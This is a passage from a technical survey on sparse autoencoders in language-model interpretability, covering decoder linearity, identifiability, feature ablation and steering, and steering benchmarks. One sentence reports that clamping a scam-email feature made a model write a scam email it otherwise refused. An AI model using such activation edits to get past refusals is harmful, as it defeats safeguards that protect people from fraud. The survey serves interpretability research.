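The fourth reason is that a powerful decoder can make a code look simple by storing the information itself. Suppose the training set has N activation vectors, x_1 to x_N. The encoder represents x_n by a single feature with activation n, and the decoder looks up x_n in row n of a table. The reconstruction is perfect and only one feature is ever active, so the autoencoder scores as well as possible on both reconstruction and sparsity. But we learn nothing about x_n from n, because all the information is in the table.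 Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warn about this kind of code in the chapter *Autoencoders* of their textbook *Deep Learning*. The lecture slides *Autoencoders* (2018) describe it as "not very realistic, but completely plausible".

A test on new activation vectors would expose the table, which has no rows for them, but it would not expose every such trick. For example, an encoder could combine 0.12 and 0.57 into 0.1527 by alternating their digits, and the decoder could separate them again. This method can pack any list of numbers into one number, to any chosen precision, and works just as well on new data.

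A linear decoder can't turn different values of the activation z_i into arbitrary vectors. If only feature i is active, the output lies on the half-line that starts at the bias b and runs in the direction d_i. With k active features, the output lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions, however powerful the encoder is. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that an autoencoder with a linear decoder, a squared-error loss and fewer features than input dimensions learns the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the best flat approximation to data.

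In the GPT-2 Small autoencoder, each set of 36 active features gives a piece with at most 36 of the 768 dimensions. There are about 10^110 ways to choose 36 features from 16,896, so the decoder has a very large number of such pieces. However, the pieces all share the same 16,896 vectors, so adjusting one vector to improve the fit in one piece also changes every other piece that uses it.

Linearity alone does not rule out uninformative solutions. A linear dictionary with one decoder vector for each data point is as uninformative as the table, and even the ordinary TopK encoder can use one. Suppose all the data points have length 1 and b is zero, and set w_n = d_n = x_n and k = 1. The dot product of x_n with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other data point is smaller. So for input x_n, the encoder selects feature n with activation 1, and the decoder returns x_n exactly.

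At the other extreme, a small dictionary with no sparsity requirement can reconstruct every vector perfectly. With two features for each coordinate, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, a linear decoder merely repeats the coordinates. The fourth argument therefore requires limits on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, as well as a linear decoder. The largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had only one feature for about every 61,000 training vectors. That is too few to store every vector separately, but the features could still describe nothing more than small groups of similar vectors.

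Dooms and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of complexity by minimum description length, which counts the information in the decoder as well as in the codes. A table for the 8 billion training vectors in *Towards Monosemanticity* would contain about 4 trillion numbers, while a linear decoder with 4,096 features contains about 2 million. The table's codes are shorter, since an index takes only 33 bits, but that saving is tiny compared with the size of the table.

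Still, the fourth argument supports any limited decoder, not just a linear one. A quadratic decoder with few coefficients also cannot store a table, and Dooms and colleagues cite the danger of unlimited decoders as a reason to use polynomials, whose complexity can be measured. The choice of a linear decoder over other limited ones therefore has to rest on the other three arguments.

### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

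Interventions on the network might expose empty solutions that reconstruction error doesn't reveal. Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. In this framework, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run the network on two inputs, move the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds "the first pair is equal" from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. An invertible function called an alignment map defines that part. It converts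 the hidden vector to new coordinates, the researchers swap some of these between the runs, and the inverse map converts the result back. The inverse thus plays a role similar to a decoder's. Researchers usually train a rotation as the alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text; that every layer maps different inputs to different hidden vectors; that at every layer, each output has some hidden vector that produces it; that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order; and that the network solves the task. Roughly, the hidden vector identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can look up what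 the algorithm would do and supply a hidden vector that gives the required output.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. With nonlinear maps, a randomly initialised network reached over 80% accuracy under interventions on the equality task. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Nonlinear maps gave near-perfect results even for randomly initialised models. With linear maps, the results for the largest model (410 million parameters) rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

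The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find one or that it will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed. The theorem's assumptions about hidden vectors also don't hold for every network. The better behaviour of linear maps is only suggestive, because they sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this better behaviour favours linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally.

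Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute its importance. In their view, a network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the network's output. A good explanation must do more, and in particular should predict behaviour on untested inputs. It is likely to do so only if the map picks out quantities that the network uses, which is part of the case for linear maps. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task. But they expect the right restriction on the map to differ between systems and tasks. Both groups therefore agree that some restriction is necessary, but it is still unclear whether linearity is the right one.

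### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They invented a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

A linear change of coordinates can make gender appear to control a verb's number in a model where it has no such effect. In a two-dimensional example, g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and s controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". All the subjects are singular, so "the man" gives (g, s) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). In the coordinates u = g and v = s − g, "the man" has u = −1 and v = 0. Replacing u with its value for "the woman" gives u = 1 and v = 0, which converts back to g = 1 and s = 1, so the verb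 becomes plural.

In autoencoder terms, u has the encoder vector (1, 0), which detects gender, and the decoder vector (1, 1), which changes both gender and number. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are compact enough. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

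They found such a map for the invented rule in Pythia-1B, and another in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions that the second map used reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. These dimensions therefore seem to matter little for addition, although the model might have compensated for their loss.

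The group speculates that sparse autoencoders could combine unrelated directions in the same way. The autoencoders' training makes this less likely than it is in alignment search, which directly rewards a map for producing the desired output. An autoencoder feature that detected gender and added number would increase the reconstruction error, unless gender and number were correlated in the data.

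### Is the dictionary unique?

Suppose the activation vectors really are sparse sums of some true directions. Even with unlimited data, a dictionary of quite different directions might fit them equally well. If only the true dictionary fits, it is identifiable. The spark condition in the previous section concerned the code for a known dictionary, but here the dictionary is also unknown.

Sparsity can make a linear dictionary identifiable. For example, if there are several decoder vectors in three dimensions, two features are active at a time, and b is zero, the data fill flat sectors, each between two decoder vectors. Every sector that involves feature 1 has d_1 as an edge, so with enough data we can find the directions from the edges. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) explains that general theorems give conditions on the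 dictionary and the codes under which the dictionary is unique except for the order and scale of its vectors.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes statistically independent sources instead of sparse ones. If the sources combine linearly and at most one of them has a normal distribution, they are identifiable up to order and scale. If they can combine nonlinearly, they are not identifiable in general. Suppose two independent sources have standard normal distributions, and their values are plotted as points in the plane. Each point is then rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The density of the points depends only on that distance, so the rotation leaves it unchanged, and the new coordinates are again independent and normal. But each new coordinate mixes both sources. A nonlinear decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same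 data from the new coordinates, so no amount of data can distinguish them from the true sources. The argument extends to other continuous distributions because a nonlinear decoder can also change the distribution of each source separately.

The comparison favours linear decoders, but they determine the directions only if the sources are sparse or have a suitable distribution. If the sources are normally distributed, they can be rotated freely, so even a linear decoder leaves the directions undetermined. Sources can also be identifiable with a nonlinear decoder if the decoder is restricted or there is extra information about the sources. Hindupur and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work by Locatello and colleagues that a method's assumptions have to match the structure of the data.

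It is much less clear that real autoencoders benefit from these theorems. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) contains an identifiability theorem that covers an unknown number of features, but the theorem limits how many can be present in each data point and requires at least as many data points as features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) summarises a proof by Cui and colleagues that sparse autoencoders recover extremely sparse features whose directions have no positive dot products. The three vectors in the plane meet this condition on dot products, but a space of n dimensions can contain at most 2n such vectors. For GPT-2 Small, that limit is 1,536, far fewer than the 16,896 features in its autoencoder.

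*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when features are less sparse, the encoder cannot fully separate them, and some come out too small or disappear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* states that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet the classical conditions. This is also hard to check, because computing the spark of a dictionary is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). The theorems therefore show what an ideal learner could do with ideal data, but experiments are needed to tell whether separate training runs find the same features.

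### The scale of a feature

Even when a dictionary is otherwise unique, the scale of its vectors is not fixed, because multiplying z_i by a positive number and dividing d_i by the same number leaves z_i d_i unchanged. Training could therefore reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking z_i and lengthening d_i, without making the code sparser, so Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder vector at length 1. Hindupur and colleagues instead set an upper limit of 1 in their definition of sparse coding, which has much the same effect because the penalty is lowest when the vectors are as long as the limit allows.

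Another remedy, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty to

λ Σ_i |z_i| ‖d_i‖.

Rescaling a feature doesn't change this penalty, so rescaling brings no advantage. The researchers considered this penalty the most important of several changes to their training method, although they had not tested each change separately. With the new method, fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training.

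After training, some researchers rescale the decoder vectors to length 1. They divide each feature's decoder vector d_i by its length ‖d_i‖ and multiply the feature's encoder vector and encoder bias by the same number. Since ReLU(cv) = c ReLU(v) for any positive c, the output doesn't change. Each feature's new activation is the length of its contribution to the output, so activations of different features are on the same scale. In a TopK autoencoder, decoder vector lengths matter even without a sparsity penalty, because the encoder ranks features by their activations, and rescaling one feature can change which ones it selects.

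## Ablation, patching and steering as vector addition

The identity

x = b + Σ_i z_i d_i + e

holds for every activation vector. Suppose a researcher changes the activation of feature i from z_i to a new value c and leaves b, e and the other activations as they are. The edited vector contains c d_i where x contained z_i d_i, and everything else cancels, so

x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i.

The change always lies along d_i, and the other features have no influence on it, as they generally would with a nonlinear decoder.

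The formula also works for a transcoder, with the MLP's output replacing x on the left. The transformer adds that output to the residual stream, so the residual stream also changes by (c − z_i) d_i.

### One formula, several edits

Suppose two features have decoder vectors d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and activations z = (2, 1), with b = 0 and e = (0.1, −0.1). The features contribute (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so x = (2.7, 0.7). The usual interventions on feature 2 differ only in c.

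| Edit to feature 2 | New value c | Change to x | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | −d_2 | (2.1, −0.1) |
| Patching from a run where z_2 = 3 | 3 | 2 d_2 | (3.9, 2.3) |
| Clamping to 10 | 10 | 9 d_2 | (8.1, 7.9) |
| Halving | 0.5 | −0.5 d_2 | (2.4, 0.3) |
| Adding 3 d_2 | 4 | 3 d_2 | (4.5, 3.1) |

Ablation tests whether the model's output on a given input depends on the feature's contribution, and it does nothing where the feature is inactive. Patching tests whether a difference in behavior between two inputs depends on the feature. One has to clamp the feature or add a multiple of d_i to find out what it does where it is normally inactive. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while clamping ("pinning") the feature at its highest observed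 value, and the resulting text fitted their interpretation of the feature.

Clamping sets the feature to the same value at every position, so it requires running the encoder to compute how much to add. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) steers by adding α d_i, which requires only the decoder vector and preserves the differences in z_i between positions. Multiplying z_i by a factor α changes x by (α − 1) z_i d_i, so it affects only positions where the feature is already active. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses this multiplication on networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions.

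Adding the same α d_i at every position is equivalent to adding it to the output bias of the preceding MLP sublayer, so one can make this edit permanent without keeping the autoencoder. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) makes a different permanent edit to image classifiers. It multiplies each weight that reads coordinate j in the final layer by 1 ± α|d_ij|, where d_ij is entry j of the feature's decoder vector, and sets negative factors to zero. Suppressing a "church" feature this way reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. But the edit rescales everything the final layer reads from coordinate j, including what other features put there, so it does not edit a single feature in the sense of the formula.

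### Edits to several features

If S is a set of features and c_i is the new value for each, the combined edit is

x′ = x + Σ_{i in S} (c_i − z_i) d_i.

The order of ablation doesn't matter, since vector addition is commutative. In the example, ablating feature 1 first gives (0.7, 0.7), and ablating feature 2 first gives (2.1, −0.1). Ablating the other feature then leaves only the error, (0.1, −0.1), in both cases.

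This assumes that the researcher computes all the activations once, from the unedited x. Encoding again between two edits can change the second one, as the next examples show. For a fixed text, edits at different positions in the same layer don't affect each other, because the activation vectors in a layer depend only on earlier layers. An edit in an earlier layer can affect one in a later layer, because it can change which features are active there.

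Patching every feature from another run replaces the whole sum and gives x′ = x_source − e_source + e. Ordinary activation patching copies the entire vector x_source, so the only difference is that feature patching keeps the original error e. If the two give different results, something in the error affects the output.

### Ablation and projection

Another way to remove feature 2 is to subtract everything in x that lies along d_2. If d_2 has length 1, this projection gives x − (x·d_2) d_2. In the example, x·d_2 is 2.18, the sum of 1 from feature 2, 1.2 from feature 1 and −0.02 from the error. The projection therefore also removes feature 1's contribution along d_2, and the result is about (1.39, −1.04).

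Ablation and projection can affect later layers quite differently. For example, a neuron with input weights (0, 1.25) responds to d_2 with strength 1 and ignores d_1. It receives 0.875 before any edit. Ablation reduces this to −0.125, all of it from the error, while projection reduces it to about −1.3, as if feature 2 had a large negative activation. A neuron with input weights d_2 instead receives 2.18 before the edit, 1.18 after ablation and 0 after projection. The signal that remains after ablation is due to interference from feature 1.

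So ablation is the right way to measure what feature 2 contributes. Projection is right for blocking every signal along a direction, whatever its source, such as when testing whether later layers use a direction found by a linear probe. The two operations give the same result if everything else in x is perpendicular to d_2, which superposition makes unlikely. The order of projections also generally matters. Projecting out d_2 and then d_1 gives (0, −1.04), but the opposite order gives about (−0.34, 0.25).

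### What to do with the error

Some methods decode the edited activations and insert the result into the model in place of x, which drops the error e. In the example, ablating feature 2 then gives (2, 0) instead of (2.1, −0.1). The difference is small only because the example has a small error.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports that its autoencoders, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If 300 perpendicular feature contributions of equal size explained exactly 65%, the reconstruction error would be about 13 times as long as any one of them. This is only a rough guide, because real contributions are neither equal nor perpendicular. But an experiment that ablates one feature and also drops the error could easily measure mostly the effect of dropping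 the error.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) replaces z_i with m z_i + a and decodes the result, so even an edit with m = 1 and a = 0 replaces x with its reconstruction x̂. A fair control is therefore the unedited reconstruction. The edited and unedited reconstructions again differ by (c − z_i) d_i, where c = m z_i + a, although the later layers start from x̂ and may respond differently than they would near x.

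Keeping the error term avoids this. One way is to add the difference between the two decodings, Dec(z′) − Dec(z), to the original vector, as *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does for image models. Another is to subtract only the feature's own contribution, as *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) does. Its autoencoder works on centred and rescaled activations, so the decoder vector has to be converted back to the original units before the subtraction. If the autoencoder divides the centred activations by a fixed number s, for example, the contribution to subtract is s z_i d_i. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also avoids introducing reconstruction error into the edited state, by adding decoder vectors directly instead of substituting an edited reconstruction.

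Dropping the error is right when the goal is instead to test whether the features alone are enough for the model to work. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* runs the robot on reconstructions for this test but keeps the error when it edits features. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* explains that researchers studying circuits can also treat the error as a separate "error node" and measure its effect alongside those of the features.

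Keeping e has a drawback too, because e can contain part of the feature the edit is meant to remove. If the true activation is 1 and shrinkage reduces the encoder's output to 0.8, the missing 0.2 d_i is in the error. Ablation then subtracts only 0.8 d_i and leaves a fifth of the feature's contribution in place.

### What the formula does not guarantee

The formula specifies x′ exactly, but it doesn't ensure that the encoder would assign the intended activations to x′. The edit changes feature j's pre-activation by

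(c − z_i) w_j·d_i,

where w_j is feature j's encoder vector. For the encoder to return exactly the intended change, w_i·d_i would have to be 1 and w_j·d_i would have to be 0 for every other feature. With more features than dimensions, this can't hold for all of them, so some interference is unavoidable, although ReLU hides part of it.

In the example, suppose the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, with biases of −0.7 and −1.18. The encoder then returns (2, 1) for x. After feature 2 is ablated, it returns (1.4, 0), although x′ still contains the full contribution 2 d_1. Ablating feature 1 next, using the new activation, would subtract only 1.4 d_1 and leave 0.6 d_1 behind.

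*Editing the Goal* (2026) measures this effect in π0.5, a robot-control network. The experiment edits features at the word that names the goal in the robot's instruction, to substitute another goal. Its autoencoder also rescales each activation vector to length 1, so an edit changes the scale of all the readings. The researchers therefore re-encoded eight times, which brought the edited features to within 0.18 of their targets. In one set of edits, a median of 46 other features switched on or off at layer 5, and 397 did at layer 0. When the researchers replaced the word instead, the medians were 61 at layer 5 and 124 at layer 0. By this count, the edit at layer 5 caused no more side effects than replacing the word, but the edit at layer 0 caused about three times as many.

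An edited vector may lie outside the range that the model normally produces. Clamping a feature to a large value can clearly cause this, but so can ablation. If two features always occur together, removing one creates a combination that the later layers never received in training. A strange output may then be a response to that combination rather than evidence of the feature's normal role.

Strong steering adds a feature but also suppresses all the other information at that position, because normalisation rescales the whole sum. If the added vector is perpendicular to x and twice as long, the sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as x. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, normalisation then reduces every existing contribution to about 45% of its former size. With an added vector 100 times as long as x, only about 1% would remain.

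Although changes to x add, their effects on the output may not. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1, two features each contributed 0.6 and the output was 0.2. Ablating either feature, or both, reduces the output from 0.2 to zero. The two separate effects therefore sum to 0.4, twice the effect of ablating both features together. Gradient-based estimates, which predict the effect of an edit without running it, have the same problem.

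*A is for Absorption* (2024) tests a two-feature edit on Gemma-2-2B that tries to change which letter the model gives as the first letter of a word. The edit sets the feature for the correct letter to zero and the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on tokens that start with that letter. With the best autoencoders in layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. It succeeded more often with dictionaries of about 16,000 features than with about 65,000. Absorption is one possible reason for the failures. If a more specific feature has taken over the old letter's direction on a token, the general letter feature is already at zero there, so setting it to zero removes nothing.

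### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known edits of this kind are Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature in the largest responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

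To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues split x into the reconstruction and the error at every token position. They clamped one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the unchanged error back, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The values are multiples of M, the highest activation they had observed for the feature in the autoencoder's training data. Clamping to 10M adds 10M d_i where the feature is inactive and 9M d_i where it is already at M, so the intervention is close to adding a constant vector.

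When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's account for the public, likewise reports that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge when the feature was turned up. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

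*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a feature that responds to many kinds of errors in computer code. With this feature set to 3 times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. At −5 times, it predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. With a feature for scam emails at 10 times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email in response to a request it otherwise refused. With a feature for AI assistants at −2 times its maximum, the model said it was a person when asked who it was. Negative settings are possible even though the encoder never outputs a negative activation, because the decoder just adds a negative multiple of d_i.

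Interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed only one feature, while in normal text several related features would be active together. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At about 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. This is probably partly due to the effect of normalisation described above.

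Templeton and colleagues consider the experiments compelling evidence for their interpretations, because they interpreted the features using only texts where the features were active, then tested them on texts where the features were inactive. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only very high activations, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". In Anthropic's own automated ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues report that weaker activations are less specific and also occur for other landmarks and tourist attractions, but they reply in effect that the strongest activations matter most for behavior.

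The clamping experiments are good evidence of what adding a large multiple of d_i does to the model. They are much weaker evidence of the feature's role at ordinary activation levels, which ablation on ordinary text tests better. A few striking examples also can't establish how reliably such edits steer models.

### Decomposing a ready-made steering vector

Steering vectors need not come from an autoencoder. One popular method, Contrastive Activation Addition, runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the final answer shows some behavior, and averages the differences between the activation vectors. It would be useful to know which features such a vector v contains. The identity for x gives an answer:

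v = mean(x⁺ − x⁻) = Σ_i mean(z_i⁺ − z_i⁻) d_i + mean(e⁺ − e⁻),

where the plus and minus signs refer to prompts with and without the behavior. The constant b cancels, and a feature that is more active on the minus prompts gets a negative coefficient.

Encoding v directly doesn't give the difference between the two codes, because the encoder is nonlinear. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied what goes wrong when a steering vector is encoded this way. They used 340 pairs of prompts to make a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They then decomposed the vector with a publicly available autoencoder for layer 14.

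Part of the problem is that a steering vector is unlike the inputs the autoencoder was trained on. It is much shorter than a normal activation vector, so the dot products w_i·v are small and the encoder's biases largely determine the result. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The strongest feature was the same for both vectors, with an activation of 89.1 for the zero vector and 95.0 for the steering vector. The next feature had activations of 35.9 and 36.3, and four of the top five features were the same.

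Making v longer doesn't solve this problem. Normal activation vectors have components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder's biases compensate for them. For example, normal activation vectors are on average strongly negative along the direction of the feature that came first in both lists, and a large positive bias brings its pre-activation back to about zero. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's removes the constant component, but the encoder still adds the bias, and multiplying v by 10 cannot restore the missing component.

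Negative coefficients would cause a second problem even if the biases did no harm. Among the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. Their coefficients in v should be negative, but the encoder can only return zero for them, so about half of the relevant features seem not to contribute to v.

When an encoder can't give one feature a negative coefficient, it can wrongly give another a positive one. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active on the minus prompts and a second that was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving away from the first feature's direction meant moving towards the second's, and the encoder activated the second feature. Similarly, with the three vectors 120 degrees apart, a nonnegative code represents "less of feature 1" with positive coefficients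 on features 2 and 3.

These problems help explain some puzzling earlier results. According to Mayne and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues found apparently irrelevant features when they decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, and found that removing these features sometimes improved steering. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that reconstructed vectors for tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation worked much worse than the originals.

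One alternative keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with an optimiser that searches for coefficients. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies one such method, gradient pursuit, to known steering vectors. This avoids the encoder's biases, but the optimiser must also allow negative coefficients. The same vector can then have several plausible descriptions, since "less of feature 1" and "more of features 2 and 3" may be equally accurate.

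Mayne and colleagues propose, but do not test, encoding the plus and minus activation vectors separately and then subtracting the codes to get the coefficients in the formula for v. The encoder then receives only normal activation vectors, and the coefficients can have either sign. This decomposition omits the average difference between the autoencoder's errors on the plus and minus vectors. Random errors tend to cancel over 340 pairs, but if the autoencoder consistently misses something that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, that part of the steering vector stays unexplained.

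*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new autoencoder on steering vectors, so they are no longer unusual inputs. Its decoder has no constant b, which suits vectors that come from subtraction. Its dictionary is small because there are probably few underlying factors. However, its activations are still nonnegative, so it needs two features to represent both more and less of the same property. An autoencoder with signed activations, such as Flovik's, could represent both with one feature if the negative direction has a meaning of its own.

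## How well steering along decoder directions works

The Golden Gate Bridge experiments involved a handful of features and no comparison with other methods. Benchmarks have since tested hundreds of features at a time, and the scores are mostly low. A low score may mean that the decoder vector points in a poor direction. It can also occur because the feature is the wrong one for the concept, the steering strength is too low or too high, or later layers turn the same edit into different effects on different prompts. Only the first cause is a fault in the decoder, so the scores are weak evidence about decoder quality until these causes are separated.

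### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder features with prompting, fine-tuning and several other kinds of steering vector. They steered the residual stream at two layers of each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for these models. They sampled 500 features per layer and used the features' automatically generated labels as the target concepts.

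The model then answered 10 ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths, with a multiple of d_i added to its activations. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is zero if any grade is zero. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, for example, while 0, 2 and 2 give 0. Wu and colleagues picked the strength that did best on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

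They also measured detection, the ability to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edit of activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
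| LoRA (fine-tuned additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

These scores are averages over the four layers. If every answer scored either 2 or 0, an average of 0.165 would mean about one answer in twelve succeeded. The difference-in-means vector did somewhat better and needs no autoencoder. It is the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it.

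The labels probably account for some of the poor result. Wu and colleagues note that the automated pipeline tends to produce labels about single tokens and misses more abstract concepts. They therefore also selected the feature that best detected each concept, using the same 144 labelled examples per concept that the supervised methods had. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept very well can still do little to produce it.

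### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To tell them apart, they first normalise a feature's decoder vector d_i and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's list.

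The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature heavily. They then find the listed token that the model now considers most likely, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p,

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The second quantity is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough.

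In practice, the output score is essentially the probability of the most likely listed token, because the rank factor is almost exactly 1 unless the score is tiny. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th among the about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features per layer and found that high input scores are typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Few features score highly on both. In Gemma 2, for example, a layer 8 feature that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength did little to the text, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with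 it at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

They then steered with these features and counted how many listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. This test is partly circular because the same token list defines both the output score and success. A repeat of the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model is better evidence because a judge grades the answer against the feature's label. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

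After filtering, the features beat ReFT-r1, the best steering vector in AxBench, at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401. At layer 20 they came fairly close to its score of 0.630. They scored below LoRA at both layers, and prompting scored about 1.07. In the abstract of the published version, Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement and say that the filtered features match existing supervised methods.

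The filter accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement. It multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The larger figure is relative to the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for autoencoder features at these layers. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features already scored well above those, so something else must differ between the two experiments. The filter also removes concepts along with features, since each concept in AxBench comes from one feature's label. The filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, which may well be easier for every method, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500.

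Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They ran the 9-billion-parameter model on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched features to users' tags for the posts. A feature matched a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the best 50 matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference.

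This result is compatible with AxBench, where choosing features by detection did not help. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each concept they were given, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the feature-tag pairs that fitted best. Their tags are also simpler than the automated labels, and prompting improved with them too. The grade for containing the concept, which depends most directly on the label, was nearly as good for steering as for prompting. Bad labels are therefore a likely reason for many of the failures in AxBench.

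Steering with more features does not reliably solve the problem of choosing one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features on three tasks, steering with the top k features of each ranking. The success rate did not keep improving as k grew under any of the rankings. Beyond some point, the additional features had little effect or steered the model in the wrong direction.

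### Do more interpretable features steer better?

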